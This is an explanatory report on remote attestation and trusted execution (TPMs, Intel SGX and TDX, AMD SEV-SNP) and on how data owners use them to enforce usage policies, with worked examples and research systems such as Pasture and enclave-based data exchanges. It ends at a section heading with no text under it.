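# Remote attestation and trusted execution as a way to enforce usage policies

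## What does remote attestation prove, and to whom?

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of which software it has loaded. One use is to enforce usage policies, which are rules on what a recipient may do with data, including who may read it, for how long, and whether the recipient may pass it on.

A data owner can write such rules but usually cannot enforce them. Suppose a hospital sends patient scans to an analytics company. The contract may require the company to delete the scans within thirty days, and encryption protects them in transit. But the company's machine has to decrypt the scans to compute on them, and then anyone who administers that machine can copy them. If the company rents the machine from a cloud provider, the provider can copy them too, because the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can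 normally read and write all the virtual machines' memory. Cloud companies vet their staff and audit access, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, that these controls are administrative and leave the underlying architecture unchanged. The same problem arises on home computers. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, mention viewers who tamper with video software to get around its copy protection.

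Attestation lets the owner check that the recipient's computer is running software that applies the policy. The owner releases the data only after this check succeeds.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, such as 256 bits for SHA-256 or 384 bits for SHA-384. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded when the computer loads it.

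The holder of a secret key can use it to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message. The signature doesn't show who the holder is, so an authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates can form a chain. AMD uses its root key to sign a key for each processor family, then uses the family key to sign a key for each chip, and the chip uses its own key to sign attestation reports. Someone checking a report needs to know only AMD's public root key beforehand.

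### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its built-in firmware loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the result to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and keys. The TPM keeps the measurements in registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. A boot register holds zeros at power-on, and after that only one operation changes it:

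new register = H(old register || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. After three stages with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register holds H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃).

In a toy example, every value has two digits, and the hash H joins the old register and the measurement into a four-digit number and takes the remainder after division by 97. The approved firmware has measurement 41, the boot loader 17 and the kernel 68. An intruder alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 18.

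| Stage | Approved boot loader | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware (41) | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Boot loader (17 or 18) | 4117 → 43 | 4118 → 44 |
| Kernel (68) | 4368 → 03 | 4468 → 06 |

The kernel is the same in both runs, yet the final values differ. The order of loading also matters, since loading the kernel before the approved boot loader would give 08. The toy function has a flaw that a real one must not have. An intruder whose register stands at 06 could load one more component with measurement 82 and return the register to the approved value of 03, since 682 is 7 × 97 + 3. With SHA-256, no existing computer can find such a component, so the intruder cannot cover up the change afterwards.

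A remote party that does not recognize the final value can learn little from it alone. The computer therefore keeps a log of the individual measurements. The remote party can recompute the chain from this log and compare the result with the register value that the TPM has signed. The log needs no protection, because a false entry would make the recomputed value differ from the signed one.

Measured boot requires everyone to trust the first code that runs, because nothing measures it. A machine with a tampered kernel still starts as usual under measured boot, and only the register value reveals the change. Secure boot, a separate mechanism that many computers use alongside measured boot, is designed to stop such a machine from starting.

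### Sealing

A TPM can also use its registers without involving a distant party. It can seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while certain registers hold certain values. Disk encryption on office laptops commonly seals the disk key to the approved boot sequence. If a thief starts the laptop from another operating system, the register values will be different and the TPM won't decrypt the key. In the toy example, the TPM won't decrypt a key sealed to 03 while the register holds 06.

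However, a legitimate update changes the registers just as an attack does, so an administrator then has to seal the secret again to the new values or use a recovery key.

Sealing matters for a usage policy because the recipient's computer often has to store data between sessions. The data can be stored encrypted on an ordinary disk, and only the approved software can recover the key. But sealing alone does not stop a recipient from restoring an old copy. If a policy allows three readings and the program keeps its count in a sealed file, the recipient can restore an earlier version of the file to get readings back, unless the program also uses a counter that cannot run backwards.

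### From a security chip to protected memory

A TPM reports on the whole computer but protects almost none of it. Once the approved kernel is running, an administrator with full rights can still read the memory of any program. The data owner also has to assess everything that booted, down to the drivers. Processor makers have since built trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operating system.

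Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in its Skylake processors in 2015, protect a single program, or part of one, inside an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and denies access to the operating system and the hypervisor, and the measurement covers only the code and data that went into the enclave. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, is therefore small. An enclave can't make system calls or access hardware directly, so developers have to do the extra work of splitting their applications in two. Ménétrey and colleagues report that most implementations left enclaves 93.5 MB of memory. The 2021 server version raised the limit to 512 GB, but to do this Intel gave up integrity and replay protection against physical attacks.

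A confidential virtual machine puts the boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Intel states that in most cases an application needs no code changes to run under TDX. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it cannot read that memory. On AMD's chips, a small separate processor on the same die generates a different encryption key for each virtual machine and keeps it from the hypervisor. Encryption alone would let the hypervisor swap in an old copy of a memory page, so the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it belongs. When a virtual machine reads one of its private pages, it gets either what it last wrote there or an error.

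SEV-SNP computes its launch measurement one page of memory at a time, much as a TPM updates a register. According to Asad and colleagues, each new value is the SHA-384 hash of a record containing the old value, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The same code at a different address therefore produces a different measurement. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system, and the starting state of the processor. It leaves out disks the guest mounts later, code the guest downloads, and everything that changes while the guest runs.

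Developers can extend the chain from there. A measured kernel can check a disk, block by block, against a hash in the measured image. SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside the guest, and a virtual TPM can run at the highest one, where the guest's kernel can't access it. TDX provides four registers that software inside the guest can update while it runs, by the same rule that a TPM uses.

| | What it measures | What it isolates | Software the data owner must trust, apart from the chip maker's |
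|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, boot loader, kernel, and anything the system goes on to measure | Its own keys and registers | Everything that runs with full rights on the computer |
| Intel SGX | Code and data loaded into one enclave | One program or part of one | The code in the enclave |
| Intel TDX | The initial image of a virtual machine, plus later entries in its registers | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system and the programs that handle the data |
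| AMD SEV-SNP | The initial memory of a virtual machine, page by page | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system and the programs that handle the data |

Isolation without attestation is of little use to a remote data owner. Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, splits the processor into a secure world and a normal world but has no built-in attestation, so outsiders cannot check what runs in the secure world. Researchers have had to design their own attestation protocols for it.

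### One report, from challenge to verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, distinguishes three roles in RFC 9334. The attester is the computer that produces the evidence, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the hospital's case, the attester is the analytics company's virtual machine and the relying party is the hospital. The verifier may be a program the hospital runs or a service it has chosen.

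On an SEV-SNP machine, following the description by Asad and colleagues, the exchange can go like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair for an encrypted connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks AMD's security processor for a report that includes this hash, for which the format reserves 64 bytes. The request travels through an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can neither read nor alter.
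3. The security processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte, with the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the launch settings, an identifier of the chip and the 64 bytes. It signs the report with the attestation key. The chip derives this key from secrets that AMD fused into it at manufacture and from the firmware version, so every chip has a different key for every version.
4. The verifier receives the report and the public key. It reads off the chip's identifier and firmware version, downloads the matching certificate from AMD, and follows the chain up to AMD's root. It also checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate.
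5. The verifier checks the signature on the report itself.
6. The verifier compares the contents with its requirements. The measurement has to equal the reference value, meaning the measurement that the verifier expects from approved software. Debugging must be off, since it would open the guest's memory to the host. The firmware must not be older than a set minimum, and the 64 bytes must match the nonce and the public key.
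7. If everything fits, the hospital sends the scans over the connection that belongs to that public key.

The sixth step matters most, because a valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, and a virtual machine full of malware can obtain one too. The 64 bytes serve two purposes. The nonce rules out an old report, and the public key ties the hospital's connection to the machine in the report. Without the key, an impostor could forward a genuine report and then receive the scans. The verifier should also keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false root along with a false certificate chain.

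SGX attests an application's enclave in two steps, according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022). The enclave first identifies itself to the quoting enclave, a special enclave from Intel on the same processor, using a code that only that processor can check. The quoting enclave then replaces the code with a signature that outside parties can check.

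Somebody has to compute the reference value, which is the expected measurement, before the launch, and that requires builds that are identical to the last byte. A different timestamp in one binary is enough to cause a mismatch. AMD offers a way to rely on a signer instead. The guest's owner signs the expected measurement and supplies it before the launch. The security processor compares it with the actual measurement and, if they differ, stops the launch before the guest runs. A verifier can then accept any image that a certain key has authorized instead of keeping a list of hashes, but it has to trust the key's holder for every future version.

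The parties that can verify SGX attestations have changed over time. Intel's first scheme, EPID, used group signatures that hid which chip had signed, and verifiers commonly sent reports to Intel's online service for checking. Intel later added the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which let others run the checks on their own infrastructure. Intel set 2 April 2025 as the closing date for the EPID service and directed its users to DCAP or to its commercial verification service, Trust Authority. A data owner has to trust whoever runs the verifier. A hospital would gain no assurance from a verifier that the analytics company controlled.

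### What a valid report leaves open

A report that passes all these checks proves that a processor whose maker vouches for it, running a known version of its firmware, loaded a particular set of bytes. It proves this only to someone who trusts the maker. For AMD, Asad and colleagues say, this means trusting that the silicon has no back doors, the root keys stay secret, the firmware has no exploitable flaws, and the certificate service issues authentic certificates. They describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That seems useful for a hospital that worries about a cloud provider's staff, but it does little for a government that suspects the chip maker itself.

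The measurement in an attestation report identifies the software that was launched, but it does not show that the software is trustworthy, since an image with a back door can be measured like any other. The report also does not show that the software is still uncorrupted, because an attacker who exploits a flaw an hour after launch does not change the launch measurement. Nor does it show where the machine is or who can open its case.

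Attestation also cannot ensure that software performs duties a policy imposes, such as notifying the data's owner on the first of each month. The host can switch off a virtual machine at any time, and neither SEV-SNP nor its attestation guarantees that it will keep running. A shutdown does not allow forbidden reads, because the data stay encrypted, but it does prevent the software from sending the notice.

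### The hardware in late 2026

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would end SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include it, and that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s while concentrating on TDX. Diamond Rapids arrives in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats*.

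Intel's reasons for ending SGX are mostly commercial. TDX became generally available only with the fifth generation of Intel's Xeon server processors, but Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, lists Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud as already selling TDX services. Splitting an application for SGX makes sense for a small critical component but becomes a burden across thousands of virtual servers. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD, which protected whole virtual machines from the start, had made the better choice for hosting companies.

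Intel and AMD are both extending the protected area beyond the processor. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's Trusted I/O let a guest verify an attached device, such as a graphics processor, and then exchange data with it inside that area. AMD's newest report format also records whether certain defenses are active, including a start-up check for manipulated memory modules, so a verifier can require them. Intel is also working on post-quantum cryptography, which attestation will need because a large quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures such as those on AMD's reports.

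The end of SGX will make usage policies harder to verify. Intel has promoted SGX as having the smallest trust boundary of any confidential computing technology in the data center. A data owner who today checks the measurement of one small enclave will, on later Xeons, have to check a virtual machine that includes an operating system. Antipov warns that organizations which use SGX to verify particular components will need to rethink their designs. Developers can reduce the difference by stripping the virtual machine down to a minimal kernel and one program. TDX may also need to change. In slides, Intel (2024) described its remote attestation as building on that of SGX, so processors without SGX will presumably need another way to sign TDX reports.

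## How can a data owner release data only to software that enforces its policy?

A data owner can use attestation to keep a file unreadable on any computer that lacks the right software. The owner encrypts the data, lets anyone copy the encrypted version, and hands over the decryption key only after an attestation report has passed the verifier's checks. This procedure is called key release, and it usually goes as follows:

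1. The owner encrypts the data with a fresh data key and attaches a policy. The encrypted file can reach the recipient by email, by download or on a memory stick.
2. The recipient's computer asks the owner for the data key.
3. The owner answers with a nonce.
4. The protected software on the recipient's computer generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The computer returns an attestation report that covers the software's measurement, the nonce and the public key.
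5. The owner checks the report and compares the measurement with the reference value. If they match, the owner encrypts the data key to the public key in the report and sends it with the policy.
6. The protected software decrypts the data key. From then on its reference monitor, the component that checks every use of the data against the policy, decides whether each request may go ahead.

The protected software must generate the key pair itself. Otherwise an administrator could generate one elsewhere, keep the private key, and decrypt the data key without running the approved software. Because the report ties the public key to the measurement, only the measured software can decrypt what the owner sends, provided the report came from the machine that holds the private key.

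Once the owner has released the data key, the reference monitor enforces the policy on the owner's behalf, on a machine that somebody else controls. *Security Enforcement Model for Distributed Usage Control* (Zhang, Seifert and Sandhu, 2008) restates the classic requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small. According to the paper, these are fairly easy to meet in a closed system. They are harder to meet on a recipient's computer, because the recipient may be the attacker.

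### The trusted reference monitor

*Peer-to-Peer Access Control Architecture Using Trusted Computing Technology* (Sandhu and Zhang, 2005) describes an early design for such a computer. Alice owns a document that Bob wants to read. Bob's computer has a TPM at the bottom, a secure kernel above it, and above that a program that Sandhu and Zhang call the trusted reference monitor. The secure kernel keeps the monitor separate from Bob's ordinary applications, which run alongside it.

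Strict separation requires each program to have private memory that no other program can read, even through a device with direct access to memory. Programs may exchange data only over protected channels. The path from the viewer to the screen needs protection too, or another program could copy the page on its way to the graphics card. For internet calls, the monitor would also check the sound card's driver. The design relied on then-new processor features, such as Intel's LaGrande Technology, for this isolation. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines now provide much of it.

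The monitor has its own key pair. The TPM lets only a monitor with the right measurement use the private key, and the TPM's attestation key signs the public key together with that measurement. *Client-side access control enforcement using trusted computing and PEI models* (Sandhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) describes a longer version of the design that adds the kernel to the chain of trust. The TPM reports on the boot sequence and certifies the kernel's key. The kernel then measures the monitor and the applications and certifies their keys.

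When Bob's monitor receives the data key and the policy, it seals both to its own measurement. Sealing the key prevents every other program on the machine from reading it. The policy must also be sealed, because if it were stored in an ordinary file, Bob could change the limit from ten views to a thousand, and the unaltered monitor would enforce the forged policy.

Each time Bob opens the document, a smaller attestation takes place inside his computer:

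1. The viewer passes the encrypted document to the monitor and asks to display it.
2. The monitor challenges the viewer.
3. The viewer returns its measurement and its public key, both signed.
4. The monitor compares the measurement with the values that the policy allows. If it finds a match, it decrypts the document with the data key, encrypts it again with a one-time session key, and sends the viewer this new copy. It also sends the session key, encrypted to the viewer's public key, and lowers the count of remaining views.

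The viewer never holds the data key, so it needs the monitor each time Bob opens the data. But it holds the readable text while Bob is looking at it, so enforcement also depends on the viewer not saving that text to disk or sending it over the network. Alice must therefore know that a viewer with a given hash behaves properly. Sandhu and Zhang leave that judgment to a company's IT department or an independent certifier.

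They also assume that the hardware resists tampering or that nobody attacks it. This is a lot to assume when the person Alice distrusts has physical possession of the computer, and later physical attacks undermined the assumption.

The design covers only reading. Sandhu, Ranganathan and Zhang explain in *Secure Information Sharing Enabled by Trusted Computing and PEI Models* that if Bob could also edit the document, someone would have to decide whether Alice, Bob or both control the new version, and what rules apply to a document assembled from parts of several others.

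### A patient record on a consultant's computer

One of Sandhu and Zhang's motivating examples is medical. A patient's primary physician sends a health record to a consultant, who may read it for a limited time but may not keep it or pass it on. Suppose the limit is fourteen days and the physician accepts one particular viewer on the consultant's office desktop. The sample policy that Sandhu and Zhang print needs only small changes:

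| Element of the policy | Sandhu and Zhang's sample | Patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Bob, in the role of employee | The consultant, in the role of specialist |
| What | View, ten times | View, for fourteen days |
| Computer | Bob's office machine | The consultant's office desktop |
| Software | One viewer, with its version, hash and certificate | One medical viewer, with its version, hash and certificate |
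| Transfer to another computer | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first row needs a separate mechanism because attestation identifies a computer, not its user. Sandhu and Zhang add a user agent, a program that handles logins and holds each user's identity key. The monitor first attests the user agent, then requests a certificate of the user's role from it.

Suppose the consultant wants to keep the record and patches the viewer to add a "save" command. The patched file has a different hash, so when the viewer requests the record, the monitor finds that the measurement doesn't match the policy and denies the request. If the consultant had patched the viewer before the first request, the physician's computer could also have denied that request, because it can include the viewer's measurement. Patching the monitor fails because the TPM will not unseal the data key for a monitor with the wrong measurement.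 The consultant could still try to corrupt the viewer in memory after it starts. The isolation between programs should prevent this, but it cannot help if the viewer itself has an exploitable flaw.

Copying the file to a laptop at home yields only the encrypted version. Also copying the sealed data key doesn't help, because the key that protects it never leaves the TPM in the office desktop, and the laptop's TPM has a different one. If the laptop requests its own data key from the physician, its report identifies it as a computer that the policy doesn't list.

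The clock is a weaker point. Sandhu and Zhang's monitor can count views, but their design includes no trusted clock, and an administrator can normally set the system time. If the consultant sets the desktop's clock back from day 15 to day 3, no program changes, so every measurement still matches. The monitor, still running as the physician approved it, calculates that eleven days remain.

Zhang and colleagues add a program called a sensor, which reports the time and the computer's location to the reference monitor. The platform measures the sensor before it runs, which stops the consultant from replacing it with one that falsifies its reports. But an unmodified sensor still reports a false time if it reads a false clock. Location has the same weakness, because their prototype infers it from the IP address or the Wi-Fi access point, and a determined recipient may be able to imitate both.

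A better monitor records the latest time it has read from the clock and stops working if the clock goes backwards. That record needs a one-way counter, for the same reason a sealed count of readings does. Alternatively, the monitor could ignore the local clock and send a nonce to the physician's server each time the record is opened. The server would sign and return the time and the nonce. The consultant can't forge or reuse that answer, but can no longer read the record without a network connection.

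No version of the design stops the consultant from photographing the screen. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that an authorized reader can always do this, and can also memorize the content or show it to somebody in the room.

### Who decides which software is acceptable?

Attestation had a more limited use before Sandhu and Zhang's design. *Attestation-based policy enforcement for remote access* (Sailer, Jaeger, Zhang and van Doorn, 2004) uses it to check computers that connect to a company's server from outside. The client runs a policy agent, and the server uses attestation to verify that the agent and the rest of the client's software are intact before it accepts the connection. Zhang and colleagues point out that this filters traffic to a server where the protected data stay. A hospital could use it to block a consultant's infected laptop from connecting, but not to control a record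 that the consultant had already downloaded.

The 2004 system used the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which extends measured boot to everything that Linux loads later. The kernel measures each program, library, kernel module and configuration file before loading it. The verifier then checks the list of measurements against a TPM register, as it would a boot log.

The verifier learns more from this than from a boot measurement, but it has to recognize every entry on the list. Zhang and colleagues consider that impractical for open environments, where people run many different programs. Their prototype therefore isolates part of the machine with SELinux, a Linux mechanism whose rules apply even to programs with administrator rights. The owner then needs measurements only for the boot sequence, the enforcement components and the programs that can interact with the protected viewer.

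Another response is to have a specialist maintain the database of known software. *Policy driven Remote Attestation* (Gopalan, Gowadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in which an outside verifier does this. A verifier that answers only yes or no would be of limited use, because organizations differ in what they accept. For example, a program can be unaltered and well known to the verifier, yet too old for a particular owner's application to run on safely.

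Gopalan and colleagues therefore write the attestation requirements into the policy itself. Their example policy lets users in the role of commander read sensitive personal data. To get that role, a user needs a certificate of membership in the group "officer" and a certificate from a named verifier that the computer passed its integrity check. The policy also requires the computer to have version 2.6 or later of glibc, the basic library that most Linux programs use. The verifier certifies which version is present without being given the policy's requirement, and the owner's side applies the rule. Two organizations can use the same verifier and set different limits.

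To request data in this system, the software on the recipient's computer first works out which certificates the policy requires, so that it collects only those. If the policy calls for attestation, the computer contacts the named verifier, receives a nonce, and sends back the signed register values and the list of measurements. The verifier returns a signed certificate. The recipient's software sends the certificate to the owner's enforcement service, which evaluates the policy and issues a use-license containing the decryption key.

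This division of labor makes policies easier to maintain, but it adds a party the owner must trust. It also means the nonce passes between the verifier and the recipient. The owner sees only the resulting certificate, and should reject one more than a few minutes old.

### Why a single check at release is not enough

A report describes a computer at one moment, while a usage policy may apply for weeks. The physician may want to end the consultant's access early because the patient has chosen another specialist, or because somebody has found a serious flaw in the approved viewer. According to Sandhu and Zhang, an owner may have to withdraw trust in an application, in the monitor, or in the computer as a whole. Withdrawing trust doesn't itself change anything on the consultant's machine, so the viewer still has the hash that the policy allows, and the monitor keeps opening the record until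 it receives notice of the withdrawal.

Sandhu and Zhang describe two ways to inform a monitor of a policy change. The owner can push the updated policy to every computer that holds the data, which requires a log of where the data went, or each monitor can pull updates by requesting them from the owner at intervals. Either way, the update is delayed while one of the machines is offline. A hostile recipient can make the delay permanent by unplugging the network cable, because a monitor that receives no update keeps applying the old policy.

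Some delay between revoking a permission and enforcing the revocation is unavoidable. Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, attribute it to the physical distance between where permissions are stored and where access is decided and enforced. If a hospital dismisses the consultant at noon, a monitor that fetched the role certificate that morning will still accept it at one o'clock. Sandhu and colleagues note that fetching a fresh policy for every use would catch such changes but would make offline reading difficult.

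A lease is a compromise between these positions. The owner grants access for a short period, and the monitor must stop allowing access when that period ends unless the owner renews the grant. For example, Gopalan and colleagues' use-licenses expire at a time the policy sets, and the recipient's computer must pass a new attestation to renew them.

With a lease, losing contact with the owner ends access instead of prolonging it. Suppose the physician grants the fourteen days as fourteen 24-hour leases. The consultant can work offline for up to a day. If the physician revokes access, the monitor ends it within a day, even if the consultant blocks every message. One-hour leases would shorten that delay but require 336 attestations over the fourteen days and a nearly constant connection. The physician's server also needs to be available, since an outage longer than the lease would lock out an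 honest consultant.

Each renewal also updates the owner's information about the machine. If the consultant has started an unknown program since the last report, the list of measurements now includes it, and the owner can decline to renew. The owner can also remove a flawed viewer from the reference values between renewals. But a new report can't undo a leak between two checks, and it still doesn't show whether a program has been corrupted in memory.

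Leases still depend on a reliable clock. If the monitor uses the system clock to decide when a lease ends, a consultant can keep the last lease from expiring by disconnecting the computer and repeatedly setting the time back. The monitor therefore needs a clock that the consultant cannot set, or it has to contact the owner each time the consultant opens the record. If it contacts the owner, the physician's server checks the time on its own clock, and the monitor only has to limit how long the record stays on screen.

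Ending an access that is already under way is the easier part, at least inside one computer. In Zhang and colleagues' prototype, a medical application could read a patient's file only while its software was intact and the computer was in an approved place. SELinux checks permissions at every read, even for a file that is already open, so the next read fails if either condition no longer holds. Checking and accessing the file took 95 microseconds, compared with 88 without the integrity check. However, SELinux cannot withdraw access to a file that a program has already mapped into its memory.

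Onward transfer needs another check, on a computer the owner may never have dealt with. Suppose the physician allows the consultant to pass the record to one radiologist, who may not pass it any further. In Sandhu and Zhang's scheme, the policy lists the acceptable people, computers and software for each step. The consultant's monitor, acting in the owner's place, challenges the radiologist's computer, checks the report, and hands over the key and the policy. The physician has to trust the monitor to check correctly, against reference values that may have gone out of date since the record left the practice.

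Limits that span several machines are harder to enforce. If Bob may view a document ten times in total on his desktop and his laptop, the two monitors have to share one count. They can move the key and the policy each time Bob changes machines, which Sandhu and Zhang call inconvenient, or rely on an online service that keeps the count. Moving the key also requires the old machine to delete its copy, but if Bob has backed up the sealed file, he can restore it afterwards, and the TPM will still open it for the unaltered monitor.

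### Offline access and proof of deletion

Leases and online counters suit an office, but a nurse on home visits may have no connection, and the hospital still needs to know afterwards which records the nurse opened. *Pasture* (Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for this case. Users can read data offline but cannot later deny having done so, and they can prove that they deleted data without reading it.

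Pasture uses a TPM register as a log and ties each decryption key to a future state of that log. Suppose the register uses the toy hash from measured boot, which takes remainders after division by 97. The nurse's log register holds 20, and the hospital wants to send a record whose hash is 35.

1. The hospital sends the hash, 35. The nurse's tablet calculates what the register would hold if it logged a reading of this record: 2035 gives 95.
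2. The TPM creates a key pair whose private key works only while the register holds 95, and signs a statement to that effect.
3. The hospital checks the statement and encrypts the record so that only this private key can open it.
4. If the nurse later decides to read the record, the tablet extends the register with 35. It now holds 95, and the TPM decrypts. The reading is in the log before the nurse sees a word.
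5. If the nurse decides to delete the record unread, the tablet extends the register with a different value, such as 60. Since 2060 gives 23, the register holds 23, and the TPM signs this value as proof.

With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to get from 23 to 95. The nurse may have kept a copy of the encrypted record but can never decrypt it. Kotla and colleagues suggest the same method for misdirected emails. A hospital that has sent a record to the wrong person could ask for a proof of deletion, which would confirm that the recipient had not read the record and never could.

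Restarting the tablet resets the register, so a dishonest nurse could delete the record, collect the proof, restart the tablet, replay the old log up to 20 and then take the other branch to 95. Pasture prevents this with a small trusted routine that runs in an isolated mode of the processor. At shutdown, the routine saves the register's value in the TPM's permanent memory. At the next start, it checks that the replayed log matches the saved value, and only then sets a second register to a value that every decryption key also requires. A counter in the TPM prevents the nurse from reusing an old shutdown record. If the power fails before the routine has run, the tablet can't recover the log and the unread records become inaccessible. Kotla and colleagues accept such losses to rule out secret reading.

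Pasture assumes less about the hardware than Sandhu and Zhang did. It allows for an attacker who can read the main memory and tap the connections between chips, but not one who can open the TPM or compromise the processor's isolated mode. Kotla and colleagues wrote a 68-page proof of the design's correctness, and a computer checked its 1,505 steps. However, they could not get the isolated mode working on their two HP test machines and had not finished adapting Pasture to the third, so the evidence for its defense against restarts comes more from the proof than from tests.

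Pasture's delays were tolerable for documents. Opening a message offline took about 470 milliseconds, and deleting one took about 20. Creating a key took up to four seconds, but this can happen in the background. In a one-week study of five office workers, Pasture would have added an average of 24 seconds to each email's delivery, mostly in the mail servers' queues. The workers opened about three quarters of their emails later than that.

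Pasture controls whether a user opens the data but does not limit what happens next. Once the nurse has opened a record, any program on the tablet might copy or forward it, so a hospital that wants to forbid forwarding still needs an approved viewer and a reference monitor. The hospital also cannot inspect the log until the tablet is back online. If the nurse loses the tablet, the hospital has to assume that somebody may have read every record for which it has no proof of deletion.

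## What have enclaves and confidential virtual machines made possible in practice?

Enclaves and confidential virtual machines let a data owner check only the software that handles the data, instead of everything on the recipient's computer. Researchers have used them to build systems that limit how often a recipient may use a dataset, delete it afterwards and control what happens to the results. Google, Apple and Meta apply the same principle in services where phones send data only to servers that pass attestation.

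### From the whole computer to one program

TPMs are far more widely available than SGX and work with existing programs, as Wagner explains in the 2024 dissertation *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments*. But a TPM-based check covers the whole computer. If the consultant installs a new printer driver, the physician's server must accept or reject software that has nothing to do with medical records. With an enclave, the driver doesn't matter because the measurement excludes it.

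*D-GATE* (Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux, 2023) notes that Intel meant SGX to protect only the important parts of an application. But rewriting programs was expensive, so companies that wanted to run them whole and unmodified turned to frameworks such as Gramine and SCONE. The framework's code then becomes part of the enclave, and the owner has to trust it too.

With confidential virtual machines, the owner has to trust a whole guest operating system. According to *Weles* (2021), processor makers leave it to the customer to secure that system and provide no way to check its integrity while it runs. *Weles* proposes an attestation protocol to provide this check for existing systems.

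### Enclaves that enforce a policy

Even a small enclave creates work for the owner if its program contains the policy. A program that allows ten readings of a record has a different hash from one that allows twenty, so the owner needs a reference value for each. *Securing Remote Policy Enforcement by a Multi-Enclave based Attestation Architecture* (zum Felde, Morbitzer and Schütte, 2021) addresses this with a design called MECT (Multi Enclave based Code from Template). The owner approves a code template, and a service on the recipient's side generates enclaves from it by filling in the policy's parameters. According to Wagner, the owner remotely attests only a central management enclave. That enclave checks the generated ones locally, and the owner's data go only to those that match the approved measurements. This keeps the trusted computing base small and simplifies attestation, but the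 owner depends on the management enclave to check every other enclave correctly.

In 2024, Lohmöller, Matzutt and colleagues, in *Complementing Organizational Security in Data Ecosystems with Technical Guarantees*, applied a similar division of labor to data exchange between companies. European initiatives such as GAIA-X want to connect companies' separate data stores, and they rely mostly on certified systems and trained staff to make recipients keep to the rules. Lohmöller and colleagues assume that recipients are malicious but cautious: a company will break a policy if it profits from doing so and expects nobody to notice. Their platform works as follows:

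1. The owner attests a key enclave, which the operator of the data exchange runs, and gives it the data key and the policy.
2. The owner encrypts the dataset, uploads it to ordinary storage and can then go offline.
3. A company requests the dataset. The key enclave checks that the policy admits this company, attests a policy enclave on the company's own computer, and sends it the key and the policy.
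4. The policy enclave checks the remaining conditions, such as how many times the company has already used the data. It then starts a processing enclave with a program that the policy allows.
5. The processing enclave fetches and decrypts the dataset, runs the analysis, and gives the company only the result.

The consultant in Sandhu and Zhang's design could photograph the record on the screen, but here nobody at the receiving company sees the data. This also makes a duty to delete meaningful, because only the enclaves hold the readable data and their approved code makes no copies that could outlast the deletion.

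The company could still submit a program that returns its input unchanged as the result, so Lohmöller and colleagues require somebody to review the programs. The policy can name one exact program or accept any program that a trusted party has audited and signed.

In a test that clustered gene sequences from datasets of up to 6 MB, the whole exchange took 50.6 times as long in SGX enclaves as without protection. Attestation accounted for very little of this, since the two remote attestations together took 138 milliseconds. Apart from the calculation itself, nearly all the time went into moving data in and out of the enclaves, because disk access happens outside and decryption inside. Lohmöller and colleagues note that TEEs that protect a complete operating system avoid this constant switching, so the slowdown is due more to SGX and their prototype than to the design.

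Limits on the number of uses are less secure than Lohmöller and colleagues suggest. They state that an attacker cannot reset the policy enclave's count, which is kept in a sealed file. But the company could return to a lower count by restoring an earlier copy of the file, as with any sealed count. Wagner adds a central state store to his own system to detect such rollbacks.

Time limits have the same weakness as on the consultant's desktop, because a TEE cannot by itself prove what time it is. A recipient can also pause a virtual machine or return it to an earlier snapshot. Meyer zum Felde and colleagues let the protected program start its analysis but make it withhold the results until it has proved the time and its location. The program must contact several reference computers, chosen by the owner and also running in TEEs. Each returns a signed statement of its clock time and the network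 delay between it and the program. A recipient can lengthen a delay but cannot send a signal faster than the network allows, so a short delay shows that the machine is near that reference computer. To falsify the time or location, the recipient would need to corrupt enough of the reference computers, which the owner's selection is meant to make infeasible.

### Attesting a chain of components

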